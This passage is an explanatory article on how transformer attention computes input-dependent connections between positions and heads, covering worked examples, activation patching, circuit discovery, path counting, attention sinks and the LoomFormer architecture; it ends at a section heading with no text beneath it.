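# Input-dependent attention patterns as dynamic wiring in transformers

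## How information moves between positions in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as a piece of text, and computes an output from it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. A transformer's layout (how many layers it has and what connects to what) and its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are fixed before use and stay the same for every input. However, the network computes the strength of the connections between positions in the text afresh for each input, through an operation called attention. A lot of information may move from the third word to the tenth in one sentence, and almost none between the same two positions in the next.

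Input-dependent attention makes it hard to work out why a model gave a particular answer, because the architecture and weights alone don't determine which connections carried information for that input.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one *position*, a place in the sequence, and the model keeps one vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the original design) for each position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a positional encoding to each embedding, a set of sine and cosine values that is different for each position.

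The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The original translation model had six in each of its two halves, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer of a present-day language model contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Each block computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. The running vector at a position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a result. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

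The feed-forward block applies the same two matrices, with a simple nonlinear function in between, to each position separately. It can change the information already at a position, but it can't bring in information from other positions. Only attention can do that. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It has to predict the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack", for example).

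After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, also used inside attention, converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### What one attention head computes

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, eight per block in the original design. Each head has its own four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $x_j$ be the head's input vector at position $j$. (The formulas here omit the rescaling that real models apply to the vectors before each block, and the constant terms, called biases, that many models add.) The head computes a *query* $x_iW_Q$ for the position $i$ that receives information, and a *key* $x_jW_K$ and a *value* $x_jW_V$ for each position $j$ that might send some. The values contain the information to be sent, and the query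 and keys determine how much of each value position $i$ receives.

First the head scores each pair of positions by the dot product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector. The division keeps the scores from growing with that length. Next comes the *causal mask*, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position receives anything from a later one. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into shares:

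$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the *attention weight* that position $i$ gives to position $j$, or how much $i$ "attends to" $j$. For each receiving position $i$, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The full table of weights for one head and one input is the *attention pattern*.

Finally, the head adds up the values in these proportions and multiplies the sum by $W_O$. Because matrix multiplication is linear, it makes no difference whether $W_O$ comes after the sum or before it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write the head's output as a plain sum over source positions:

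$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = xW_VW_O$$

Each term $a_{ij}f(x_j)$ is the *contribution* of position $j$ to position $i$ through this head, and its size depends on both the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and $f(x_j)$. The attention block adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream at position $i$.

### What training fixes and what the input sets

The word "weight" has two meanings here that are often confused. The *model's* weights are the entries of matrices such as $W_Q$ and $W_V$. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. The *attention* weights $a_{ij}$, like the queries and keys, are computed from each input and are not stored in the model's file.

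An ordinary neural network layer computes something like $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j$. This sum has the same form as the attention head's, but its connection strengths $w_{ij}$ are learned constants. If $w_{ij}$ is near zero, input $j$ hardly affects output $i$ through that connection, and anyone can see this by inspecting the trained network's weights. An attention head computes the corresponding weights from the input. The function $f$ stays fixed, although its output $f(x_j)$ varies with $x_j$.

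Elhage and colleagues make the same separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns frozen, whatever the tokens are. In the attention-only models they study, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity was in the patterns.

In a transformer with more than one layer, earlier heads can also alter where later heads attend. By the second layer, $x_j$ includes whatever the first layer's heads added to it, and the second layer's heads compute their queries and keys from these updated vectors. Elhage and colleagues consider this influence of earlier heads on later ones probably the most radical difference between two-layer and one-layer attention-only transformers.

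### One head worked by hand

A very small head is enough to show the pattern change while the matrices stay put. Let each vector have two numbers. The first marks names (+1 for a person, −1 for a place) and the second marks question words (+1 for "who", −1 for "where"). The embeddings are then:

- "Mary" = (1, 0)
- "Paris" = (−1, 0)
- "who" = (0, 1)
- "where" = (0, −1)

There is no positional encoding. The queries, keys and values are single numbers, so $d_h = 1$ and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ changes nothing. The matrices are

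$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The query is twice the second number, the key is the first number, and $f$ keeps the first number and sets the second to zero.

In the input "Mary Paris who", the query of "who" at position 3 is 2. The keys are 1 for "Mary", −1 for "Paris" and 0 for "who" itself, so the scores are 2, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 0.135 and 1, which sum to 8.524. Dividing each by the sum gives attention weights of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. The head's output is 0.867 × (1, 0) + 0.016 × (−1, 0) + 0.117 × (0, 0), or (0.851, 0).

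Now change the last token to "where". The query becomes −2 and the scores become −2, 2 and 0.

| Input | Weight on position 1 ("Mary") | Weight on position 2 ("Paris") | Weight on position 3 (itself) | Output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Paris who | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | (0.851, 0) |
| Mary Paris where | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | (−0.851, 0) |

The other two rows of the pattern are identical for both inputs. Position 1 can attend only to itself, with weight 1. Position 2 has a query of 0, so it splits its attention evenly between "Mary" and "Paris".

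The vectors for "Mary" and "Paris" are the same in both runs, and so are the outputs of $f$ for them. But the weight on the link from position 1 to position 3 is about 55 times larger in the first run.

Some heads in trained models behave much like this. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) analysed how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some of the heads involved, called "name movers", attend from the last position to a name and copy it into the prediction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name over 500 such prompts. They then replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Changing this one token elsewhere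 in the sentence redirected the heads, which now attended to "John" much as they had attended to "Mary".

### Interventions

Observing a large attention weight doesn't establish that the output depended on it. To test this, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change one thing inside the model during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed from the altered value, and compare the output with that of a normal run. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the notation of causal inference to write this comparison as the difference between $f(\mathbf{x})$ and $f(\mathbf{x}\mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(\mathbf{x})=\tilde h))$, where $f$ is the whole model, $f^c(\mathbf{x})$ is what component $c$ would normally compute on the input $\mathbf{x}$, and $\tilde h$ is the value that replaces it.

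The most common intervention is *activation patching*, in which the replacement value comes from a run on another input. Zhang and Nanda describe it with three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the internal activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one activation from the first run, such as the output of a single head. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried information important to the answer. Experimenters can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the model stops giving the right answer. They usually measure the effect by the change in the probability of the right answer and the change in the logit difference, the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one.

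Suppose an experimenter runs "Mary Paris who" through the small head above, but replaces the head's output at position 3 with its output from "Mary Paris where". The residual stream there becomes (−0.851, 1) instead of (0.851, 1). If a later layer chose between a person and a place by the sign of the first number, the answer would flip, and the experimenter would conclude that the head's output affects the answer.

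But (−0.851, 1) is also a vector that neither normal run produces. A weakness of patching is that it may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Ferrando and colleagues raise this worry mainly about replacing activations with zeros or noisy values. The choice of corruption does affect the results. On the name task, Zhang and Nanda identified different sets of heads depending on whether they swapped a token or added random noise to its embedding. Null results also need careful interpretation, because *Interpretability in the Wild* found heads that compensate when other heads stop working.

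### Circuits

Researchers can combine interventions on many components to identify a *circuit*, a subgraph of the model's computation that is said to produce a particular behaviour. The nodes of the full graph are usually the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from one component to another if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers identified 26 attention heads for the name task using path patching, a variant of activation patching that alters only chosen connections between components.

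*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that the precise definition of a circuit varies across the literature. The circuit found also depends on the method used to find it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

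A circuit for a task also doesn't have to be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) disabled circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks in five models. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

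An edge between two heads also does not by itself show which token influenced which, because it leaves out the positions involved. The study of the name task counted the same head at two positions as separate nodes, but Makou and colleagues' circuits do not. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses a graph that keeps positions separate. Its nodes are the vectors at each position after each block, and its edges include the attention links between them.

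### The question

A transformer's wiring diagram rules out far less than an ordinary one. If no wire runs from a switch to a lamp, an electrician tracing a fault in the lamp can ignore the switch. In a transformer, there are no links from later positions to earlier ones, but otherwise almost everything connects to everything downstream of it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore describes the edges as only "possible computational pathways". Ferrando and Voita point out that all of these edges are present every time the model runs, while the computations that matter for any one prediction are probably a small part of the whole. The model sets the strength of its connections for each input, so the diagram doesn't show how strong a link will be. In the small head, the link from "Mary" to position 3 was present in both runs, but its weight was 0.867 in one and 0.016 in the other.

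## What the fixed architecture permits and forbids

A transformer's architecture determines which vectors can directly affect which others before the model runs. We can represent this as a graph with a node for every position and layer. Node $(j,\ell)$ stands for the vector at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, and layer 0 holds the embeddings. One node links to another if the architecture lets the first vector directly affect the second for some choice of weights and some input. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) states that in models with a causal mask, a vector depends only on the vectors at its own position and earlier positions, one layer below. So $(j,\ell-1)$ links to $(i,\ell)$ whenever $j\le i$.

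The link from a position to itself combines the residual stream, the feed-forward block and the position's attention to itself. A link from position $j$ to a different position $i$ can only come from attention, but it covers two effects. Position $j$ supplies a value to $i$, and the key of $j$ helps determine how $i$ divides its attention among the positions it can attend to.

This is a graph of *permitted dependence*. If no path leads from one node to another, the second cannot depend on the first, whatever the weights or input. If a path exists, the second may or may not depend on the first for a given input.

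### The firm limits

With a causal mask, every link leads to the same position or a later one, and so does every chain of links. In "Mary Paris who", the word after "Paris" cannot affect the vectors at "Paris" in any layer. The mask rules out links for half of all ordered pairs of different positions, but every token in the prompt still has a permitted path to the last position, from which a language model predicts the next token.

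The limit also depends on the mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the causal mask with a prefix mask, which lets the first $K$ positions attend to one another in both directions, so later tokens in the prefix can affect earlier ones.

Within one forward pass, links also lead only upwards, one layer at a time. If layer 9 computes something at position 3, position 7 can receive it in layer 10 at the earliest. Layer 4 at position 7 can't use it, even though position 7 comes later in the text. When a model generates text, each token it chooses enters at layer 0 of a new position, so a result from the top layers can get back to the bottom ones, but only to the extent that it influenced the choice of token.

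Some models use a sliding window, in which each position attends only to itself and the $w-1$ positions before it. One layer then carries information at most $w-1$ positions forward, and $L$ layers carry it at most $L(w-1)$. With a window of 4 and 3 layers, position 10 can depend on position 1 but position 11 can't. With a window of 4,096 and 32 layers, the limit is 131,040 positions.

In practice, stacked sliding windows may reach much less far than the $L(w-1)$ positions that $L$ layers with a window of $w$ tokens allow. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is proportional to the window size alone, however many layers the model has, because information gets diluted as it passes through the layers and the residual connections make distant influence decay exponentially. Tokens beyond $L(w-1)$ positions have no effect at all, but the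 strength of influence within that range may be small and has to be measured.

### How many paths remain

Between two positions that the mask does connect, the graph usually contains a huge number of paths. A path from position $j$ to position $i$ is a list of the positions it occupies after each layer, and this list can never go down. With three layers, there are six ways to get from position 1 to position 3. The path can make the whole jump in any one of the three layers, or it can stop at position 2 and make the two moves in any two of them. In general, a path has to spread $d=i-j$ steps over $L$ layers, which it can do in

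$$\binom{L-1+d}{d}$$

ways. For positions 10 apart in a 12-layer model, this is $\binom{21}{10}=\binom{21}{11}=352{,}716$.

| Distance between the positions | Paths through 12 layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 78 |
| 10 | 352,716 |
| 100 | about 470 trillion |

In these numbers, all the heads in a layer count as one link. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every move to a new position can go through any of 12 heads. Counting the heads separately raises the figure for a distance of 10 from 352,716 to about 25 trillion.

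The paths correspond to terms in the mathematics. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) writes the sensitivity of a model's output to its input as a product over layers. Let $J_\ell$ be the matrix of derivatives for what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. For two layers the product is

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

The term $I$ is the path that stays in the residual stream. $J_1$ and $J_2$ each use attention in one layer, and $J_2J_1$ uses it in both, so it can pass through an intermediate position. Barbero and colleagues prove a related upper bound. The sensitivity of the final vector to an input token is at most a constant times the sum, over all paths, of the product of the attention weights along each path, with a term added at each step for the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) extends the bound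 to several heads by summing their weights at each step. Because Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as independent of the input, their bound leaves out any effect that a token has by changing where the model attends.

Because there are so many paths, one position can depend on another even when the direct link between them is weak. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) separates the direct connection from a source token to a destination from the indirect ones that run through tokens in between. The destination's attention pattern controls how much it takes directly from the source, but not how much of the source is already mixed into the intermediate tokens. The destination can therefore give the source a weight near zero and still receive much of the source's information through an intermediate token.

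### What the layout predicts on average

Early tokens tend to gain influence because more paths lead from them to later positions. Suppose that every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, and that each layer outputs only the resulting average. After one layer, the vector at position 3 contains equal shares of the first three tokens. After two layers, the first token's share has risen to 0.61 and the third token's has fallen to 0.11, because the first token also arrives through positions 1 and 2. If each layer instead outputs half the average and half its input, as a crude model of the residual stream, the third token's share after two layers is 0.44.

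| Position 3 after two layers | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Half attention, half residual | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The second row is high at both ends and low in the middle. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the same model of equal attention explains why language models make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. He measured how strongly each input position affected the final vector in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens. The measurements formed the predicted U shape, and their ranking of positions correlated at 0.99 with the predicted ranking.

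Wu and colleagues proved that in attention-only networks, the first token's share tends to 1 as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows that this collapse is not inevitable in models with residual connections. Depth can also override a preference for nearby tokens. In a model where each layer's attention decays with distance, Wu and colleagues find that the cumulative share peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$, where $m$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is one less than the number of layers. If each step back multiplies the attention by about 0.6 ($m=0.5$), the peak in a 12-layer model lies about 17 positions back, even though every layer favours the nearest positions.

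These are averages over position, so they leave much undetermined about any particular prompt. When Chowdhury repeated his measurement on a trained Qwen2, he found the same U shape with sharp spikes on top. He then joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, and the spikes lined up with the boundaries between them. The untrained model had no such spikes, so training had added a response to the content.

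Barbero and colleagues found something similar by prompting Gemini 1.5. They asked it to copy the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. Copying a zero from the start of the string was easier, as the path counts would suggest. A hint in the prompt that the digit isn't necessarily a one helped significantly, even though it changed neither the architecture nor the weights.

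### Why softmax never removes a permitted link

A trained model can't make the graph for a given input exactly sparse by switching off permitted links, because the exponential $e^s$ in the softmax is positive for every finite score $s$. If one position scores 20 below the only other position available, it still gets an attention weight of about 0.000000002. Only the mask, which sets scores to minus infinity, produces a weight of zero.

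Wu and colleagues attribute their result about the first token to softmax, which never fully disconnects that token in any layer. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can disconnect links if it replaces softmax. They cite experiments in which this replacement reduced attention sinks, which are tokens that draw large attention weights but add little to the result. But ReLU would remove different links for different inputs, and the graph of which tokens are allowed to depend on which would stay the same.

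Rounding can also nearly erase a dependence that the architecture permits. Barbero and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 7B pairs of prompts containing a row of 1s, where one prompt had an extra 1 at the end. At around 50 digits, the difference between the two final vectors was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. Every attention weight involved was positive in theory, but the model could barely distinguish the two prompts. Anyone who wants a sparse graph for one input has to choose a threshold below which a link no longer counts, because the architecture doesn't supply one.

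### Links from earlier heads to later heads

Besides the links between positions, there are links between layers at the same position, where a later head reads what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated sequence by using the output of an earlier head that attends to the previous token.

Here the connection strengths come from constants. Let $z_p$ be the weighted sum of values that head $p$ computes at some position, before multiplication by its output matrix $W_O^{(p)}$. A later head reads the stream through three inputs, its query, key and value, and input $r$ uses the matrix $W^{(r)}$. That input receives $z_pW_O^{(p)}W^{(r)}$ from head $p$. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the two matrices a *virtual weight*. Training fixes it, and anyone can compute it from the model's file. If it is zero, input $r$ receives nothing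 directly from head $p$, whatever text the model is given.

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, ask how much the input can change about this wiring. They call each head's output a writer and each of its three inputs a reader, and give every writer–reader pair an adjustable number $c_{pr}$ for the current token:

$$u_r = \sum_p c_{pr}\, z_p\, \bar C_{pr}, \qquad \bar C_{pr} = W_O^{(p)}W^{(r)}$$

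Here $u_r$ is what reader $r$ receives from the earlier heads. The numbers $c_{pr}$ form the *wiring matrix* $C$, with a row for each writer and a column for each reader.

In a standard transformer, the input has little control over $C$. The rescaling before each block multiplies everything at a position by one common factor, so it can't favour one writer over another. A head can attend to a token that has almost nothing to offer, in which case its output is close to zero. This switches off the writer. It also switches off the head's own readers, because what they receive no longer affects anything. So the input can turn whole rows and whole columns of $C$ on or off, and the matrix always has the form

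$$C = g\,g'^{\top}$$

where $g$ lists which writers are on (times the common factor) and $g'$ lists which readers are on. Such a matrix has rank at most one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. Its nonzero entries form a rectangle in which every active writer connects to every active reader, wherever the virtual weight allows it. Xiao and colleagues call an architecture with this restriction *node-gated*.

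Suppose that at some token reader 1 should receive only head A, and reader 2 only head B. The model has to leave both heads and both readers on, which gives the wrong matrix:

$$\text{wanted: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{obtained: } \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the heads output the numbers 2 and 5 and all virtual weights are 1, both readers get 7. Training could avoid this by setting the virtual weights from A to reader 2 and from B to reader 1 to zero. But this would remove those connections for every input, including a token where reader 2 needs head A's output.

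### The price in spare heads

A transformer might get around the restriction by keeping several heads for the same job and switching on whichever one fits. Xiao and colleagues calculate how many it would need if each of $R$ readers must be able to receive any one of $n$ earlier heads, independently of what the other readers receive. While one reader uses its chosen head, up to $R-1$ other heads are active for the other readers. One of the heads kept for that reader's job must therefore receive the chosen head and none of the other active ones.

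With two readers, this takes fairly few spares. Four per reader are enough for six earlier heads, because four spares form six different pairs and each earlier head can have its own pair that receives it. Any two active heads have different pairs, so at least one spare receives the wanted head without the other. The number of spares per reader grows only like $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of earlier heads.

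The number of spares each reader needs grows much faster when there are more readers. Once $R-1$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, it is proportional to $n$. The last layer of GPT-2 small has 36 readers (a query, a key and a value for each of 12 heads) and 132 earlier heads. By the theorem, each reader would need 132 spares, one for every earlier head.

The theorem's requirement that every possible assignment of heads to readers be available is extreme, though, and nobody has shown that language needs more than a small fraction of them. Treating heads as simply on or off is also an idealisation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a head that is "off" still outputs a little, and that so many heads share the residual stream that virtual weights are rarely exactly zero. Looking for zeros in the matrix products therefore rules out very few connections, much as it does with the attention weights.

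The theorem also covers only direct links, in which a later head reads exactly what an earlier head wrote. Two other routes depend on the input.

The restriction applies to the wiring at a single position, so one way around it is for heads A and B to write their useful outputs at different positions. A later head can then choose between them by attending to one position or the other.

The other goes through the feed-forward blocks. Xiao and colleagues leave these out of the theorem, and in an appendix they show that a feed-forward block can route between heads. Say that the residual stream contains a marker $m$ that is 1 when reader $r$ should receive head $p$ and 0 when it shouldn't, and that no entry $z$ of the head's output exceeds $\Lambda$ in size. The block then computes

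$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z-\Lambda(1-m)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-z-\Lambda(1-m)\big)$$

With $\Lambda=10$ and $z=3$, this gives 3 − 0 = 3 when the marker is 1, and 0 − 0 = 0 when it is 0. The block writes the result to a part of the stream that only reader $r$ reads.

So a standard transformer can choose which head reads from which, with the help of the layer in between, but this takes extra parameters. Xiao and colleagues estimate that routing every earlier head to every reader of a layer would take $n_h$ times as many parameters as all the preceding blocks combined, where $n_h$ is the number of heads per layer (12 in GPT-2 small). But the construction needs only two hidden units per number copied. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, so all four connections in the example with A and B would take 512 of the 3,072 hidden units in one feed-forward block. That is practical if the model needs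 only a few such switches. Xiao and colleagues say they prove no lower bound, so smaller constructions may exist.

Node gating restricts direct links between heads much more than it restricts the model as a whole. Someone tracing causes can use the fixed virtual weights to see what a later head would read directly from an earlier one, but not what reached the later head after a feed-forward block changed or blocked the signal.

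### An architecture with adjustable links between heads

Xiao and colleagues prove these results to motivate a rival architecture, LoomFormer, which gives each position a second residual stream, a small memory with several slots. Each head writes its output to the memory with a key $k_p$, and each reader retrieves a mixture with a query $q_r$, so $c_{pr}$ is the dot product of $k_p$ and $q_r$. The model recomputes the keys and queries at every token. Suppose head A writes with the key (1, 0) and head B with (0, 1). If reader 1 uses the query (1, 0) and reader 2 uses (0, 1), the result is the wiring matrix that node gating couldn't produce. The two readers can swap their queries at the next token.

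To test whether a trained model uses this freedom, Xiao and colleagues gave a 2.8-billion-parameter LoomFormer a list of countries and capitals that ended with "Germany:". It predicted "Berlin" with probability 0.65. They then left the keys alone but made the model read its memory at the colon with the queries it had computed one token earlier, at "Germany". Reusing the earlier queries in layer 19 alone lowered the probability to 0.54, and reusing them in all layers lowered it to 0.41.

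The result suggests that the change in wiring between the two tokens contributed to the answer. But it comes from a single prompt, and the model still gave "Berlin" a substantial probability when every layer used the earlier token's queries. As with other interventions, some of the drop may come from putting the model in an unnatural state. The model is a LoomFormer, built and trained to rewire itself, so the experiment can't show how much a standard transformer loses by lacking this ability.

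With 432 million parameters, LoomFormer reached a validation loss of 2.266, against 2.443 for a standard transformer (lower is better). A version that Xiao and colleagues trained with fixed keys and queries reached 2.344, keeping 56% of the improvement. As a rough estimate, a little under half of the gain therefore depended on choosing the wiring for each token. A larger LoomFormer matched the average score of Pythia-12B, an open model with about four times as many parameters, on ten benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. All these figures come from the architecture's designers.

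### Other designs

Several other designs also make the links between layers depend on the input, and Xiao and colleagues compare them by the highest possible rank of the wiring matrix.

Hyper-Connections keep several parallel residual streams, typically four, and use their contents to compute how each layer reads from, writes to and mixes them. A later variant, mHC, constrains the mixing. Attention Residuals give each attention or feed-forward block a softmax-weighted mixture of all earlier blocks' outputs instead of the usual running sum. MUDDFormer, an earlier design by Xiao and colleagues, forms separate mixtures of earlier layers' outputs for the queries, keys and values.

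| Design | What the input can adjust at a position | Highest rank of the wiring matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Whole heads, on or off | 1 |
| Hyper-Connections and mHC | How each layer uses the parallel streams | 1 |
| Attention Residuals | The mixture of earlier outputs that each block receives | 1 |
| MUDDFormer | The mixture of earlier layers, separately for queries, keys and values | 3 |
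| LoomFormer | Which earlier heads each query, key and value receives | Twice the number of heads per layer |

The rank measures only how differently the readers within one layer can be wired. Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals have the same rank as a standard transformer, but they can weight earlier layers differently depending on the token. These weights are the same for every head in the receiving layer, and they apply to each earlier layer's output after the outputs of its heads have merged.

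In a standard transformer, an analyst can compute the direct links between heads once and reuse them for every input. In LoomFormer, most of these links change from token to token, so the analyst would have to record them on each run, along with the attention patterns.

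## Attention weight and actual contribution

Position $j$ contributes $a_{ij}f(x_j)$ to position $i$, which depends on both the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and the transformed vector $f(x_j)$. If that vector is very short, even a large weight adds little. Attention patterns are easy to record and plot, but they show only the weights, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that position $j$ matters a lot to position $i$.

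### Measuring the length of a contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose measuring the length, or norm, of the whole contribution:

$$\|a_{ij}f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, but A's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1 and B's has a norm of 2. A's contribution then has a norm of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B's has a norm of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so A contributes a fifth as much as B despite having four times the attention weight.

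To find out how often this happens in a trained model, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 sequences of up to 128 tokens from Wikipedia. BERT is an early Google language model with no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each sequence contained two paragraphs, with a special token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

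Within a head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ was on average 22% of its mean, so a typical norm lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average. Two tokens at the ends of that range differ in norm by a factor of about 1.6, so a token with three times the other's attention weight contributes more even if its norm is the smaller one. Some heads varied much more, and in the most variable one, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

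The mismatch was worst for the tokens that attracted the most attention. For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and the norm of the transformed vector was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter when the separator got more attention. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Judged by the length of their contributions, separators and punctuation contributed little in BERT despite their large attention weights.

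BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, which a plot of attention weights would not show. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the norm of its vector was 0.75, but between rarity and attention weight it was only 0.06.

Some outside support for the norm measure comes from machine translation, where human annotators have marked which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to recover these pairs from a translation model's attention, and the norms gave more accurate pairs than the weights did.

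However, norms measure only length, so they don't show when contributions cancel out. In the small head from the first section, position 2 of "Mary Paris who" gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the first two tokens, whose contributions are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Both have a length of 0.5, but the head's output is zero. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes instead compare each contribution with the sum it goes into.

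### Why a head attends to a token that adds little

In most large language models, the main attention sink (a token that draws large weights but adds little) is the first token, which is often a special start-of-text token with no meaning of its own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that this token receives an average weight of at least 0.8 from 46% of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 78% of heads in the one with 405 billion.

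The usual explanation is that the weights have to sum to 1, so a head still has to attend to some token when none is relevant. If it attends to a token with a very short transformed vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the start token has the shortest value vector in the paper's example and the apostrophe has the longest. The head's output is therefore substantial when the previous token is an apostrophe and close to zero otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly interpret BERT's attention to the separator token as contributing almost nothing. They cite an earlier finding that changing the size of those attention weights doesn't affect BERT's predictions.

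The short value vector is surprising because the first token's vector in the residual stream is usually enormous. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced what happens in Llama 2 7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so the text that follows doesn't affect how the attention blocks process it. The feed-forward block in the second layer then adds extreme values to a few of the vector's coordinates. Before each later block, rescaling brings every vector to a standard length, which leaves the first token's other coordinates close to zero.

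With three coordinates, for example, (1000, 3, −2) becomes about (1.73, 0.005, −0.003), and (1000, −5, 4) becomes about (1.73, −0.009, 0.007). The two vectors are now nearly identical. The first token therefore has almost the same key in every prompt, and heads can learn queries that match it. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced these extreme values when placed first.

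*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still gets high attention scores because its key lies at a small angle to the queries.

Extreme activations usually produce the attention sink, but a sink can form without them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token jumps at the same layer as the length of its vector, and concluded that the long vector triggers the sink. Sun and colleagues tested the connection by training 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of rescaling. One kind reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 42%. A small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found that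 one change of architecture reduced the largest activations by 60%, while the attention going to sinks rose slightly.

### What models gain from sinks

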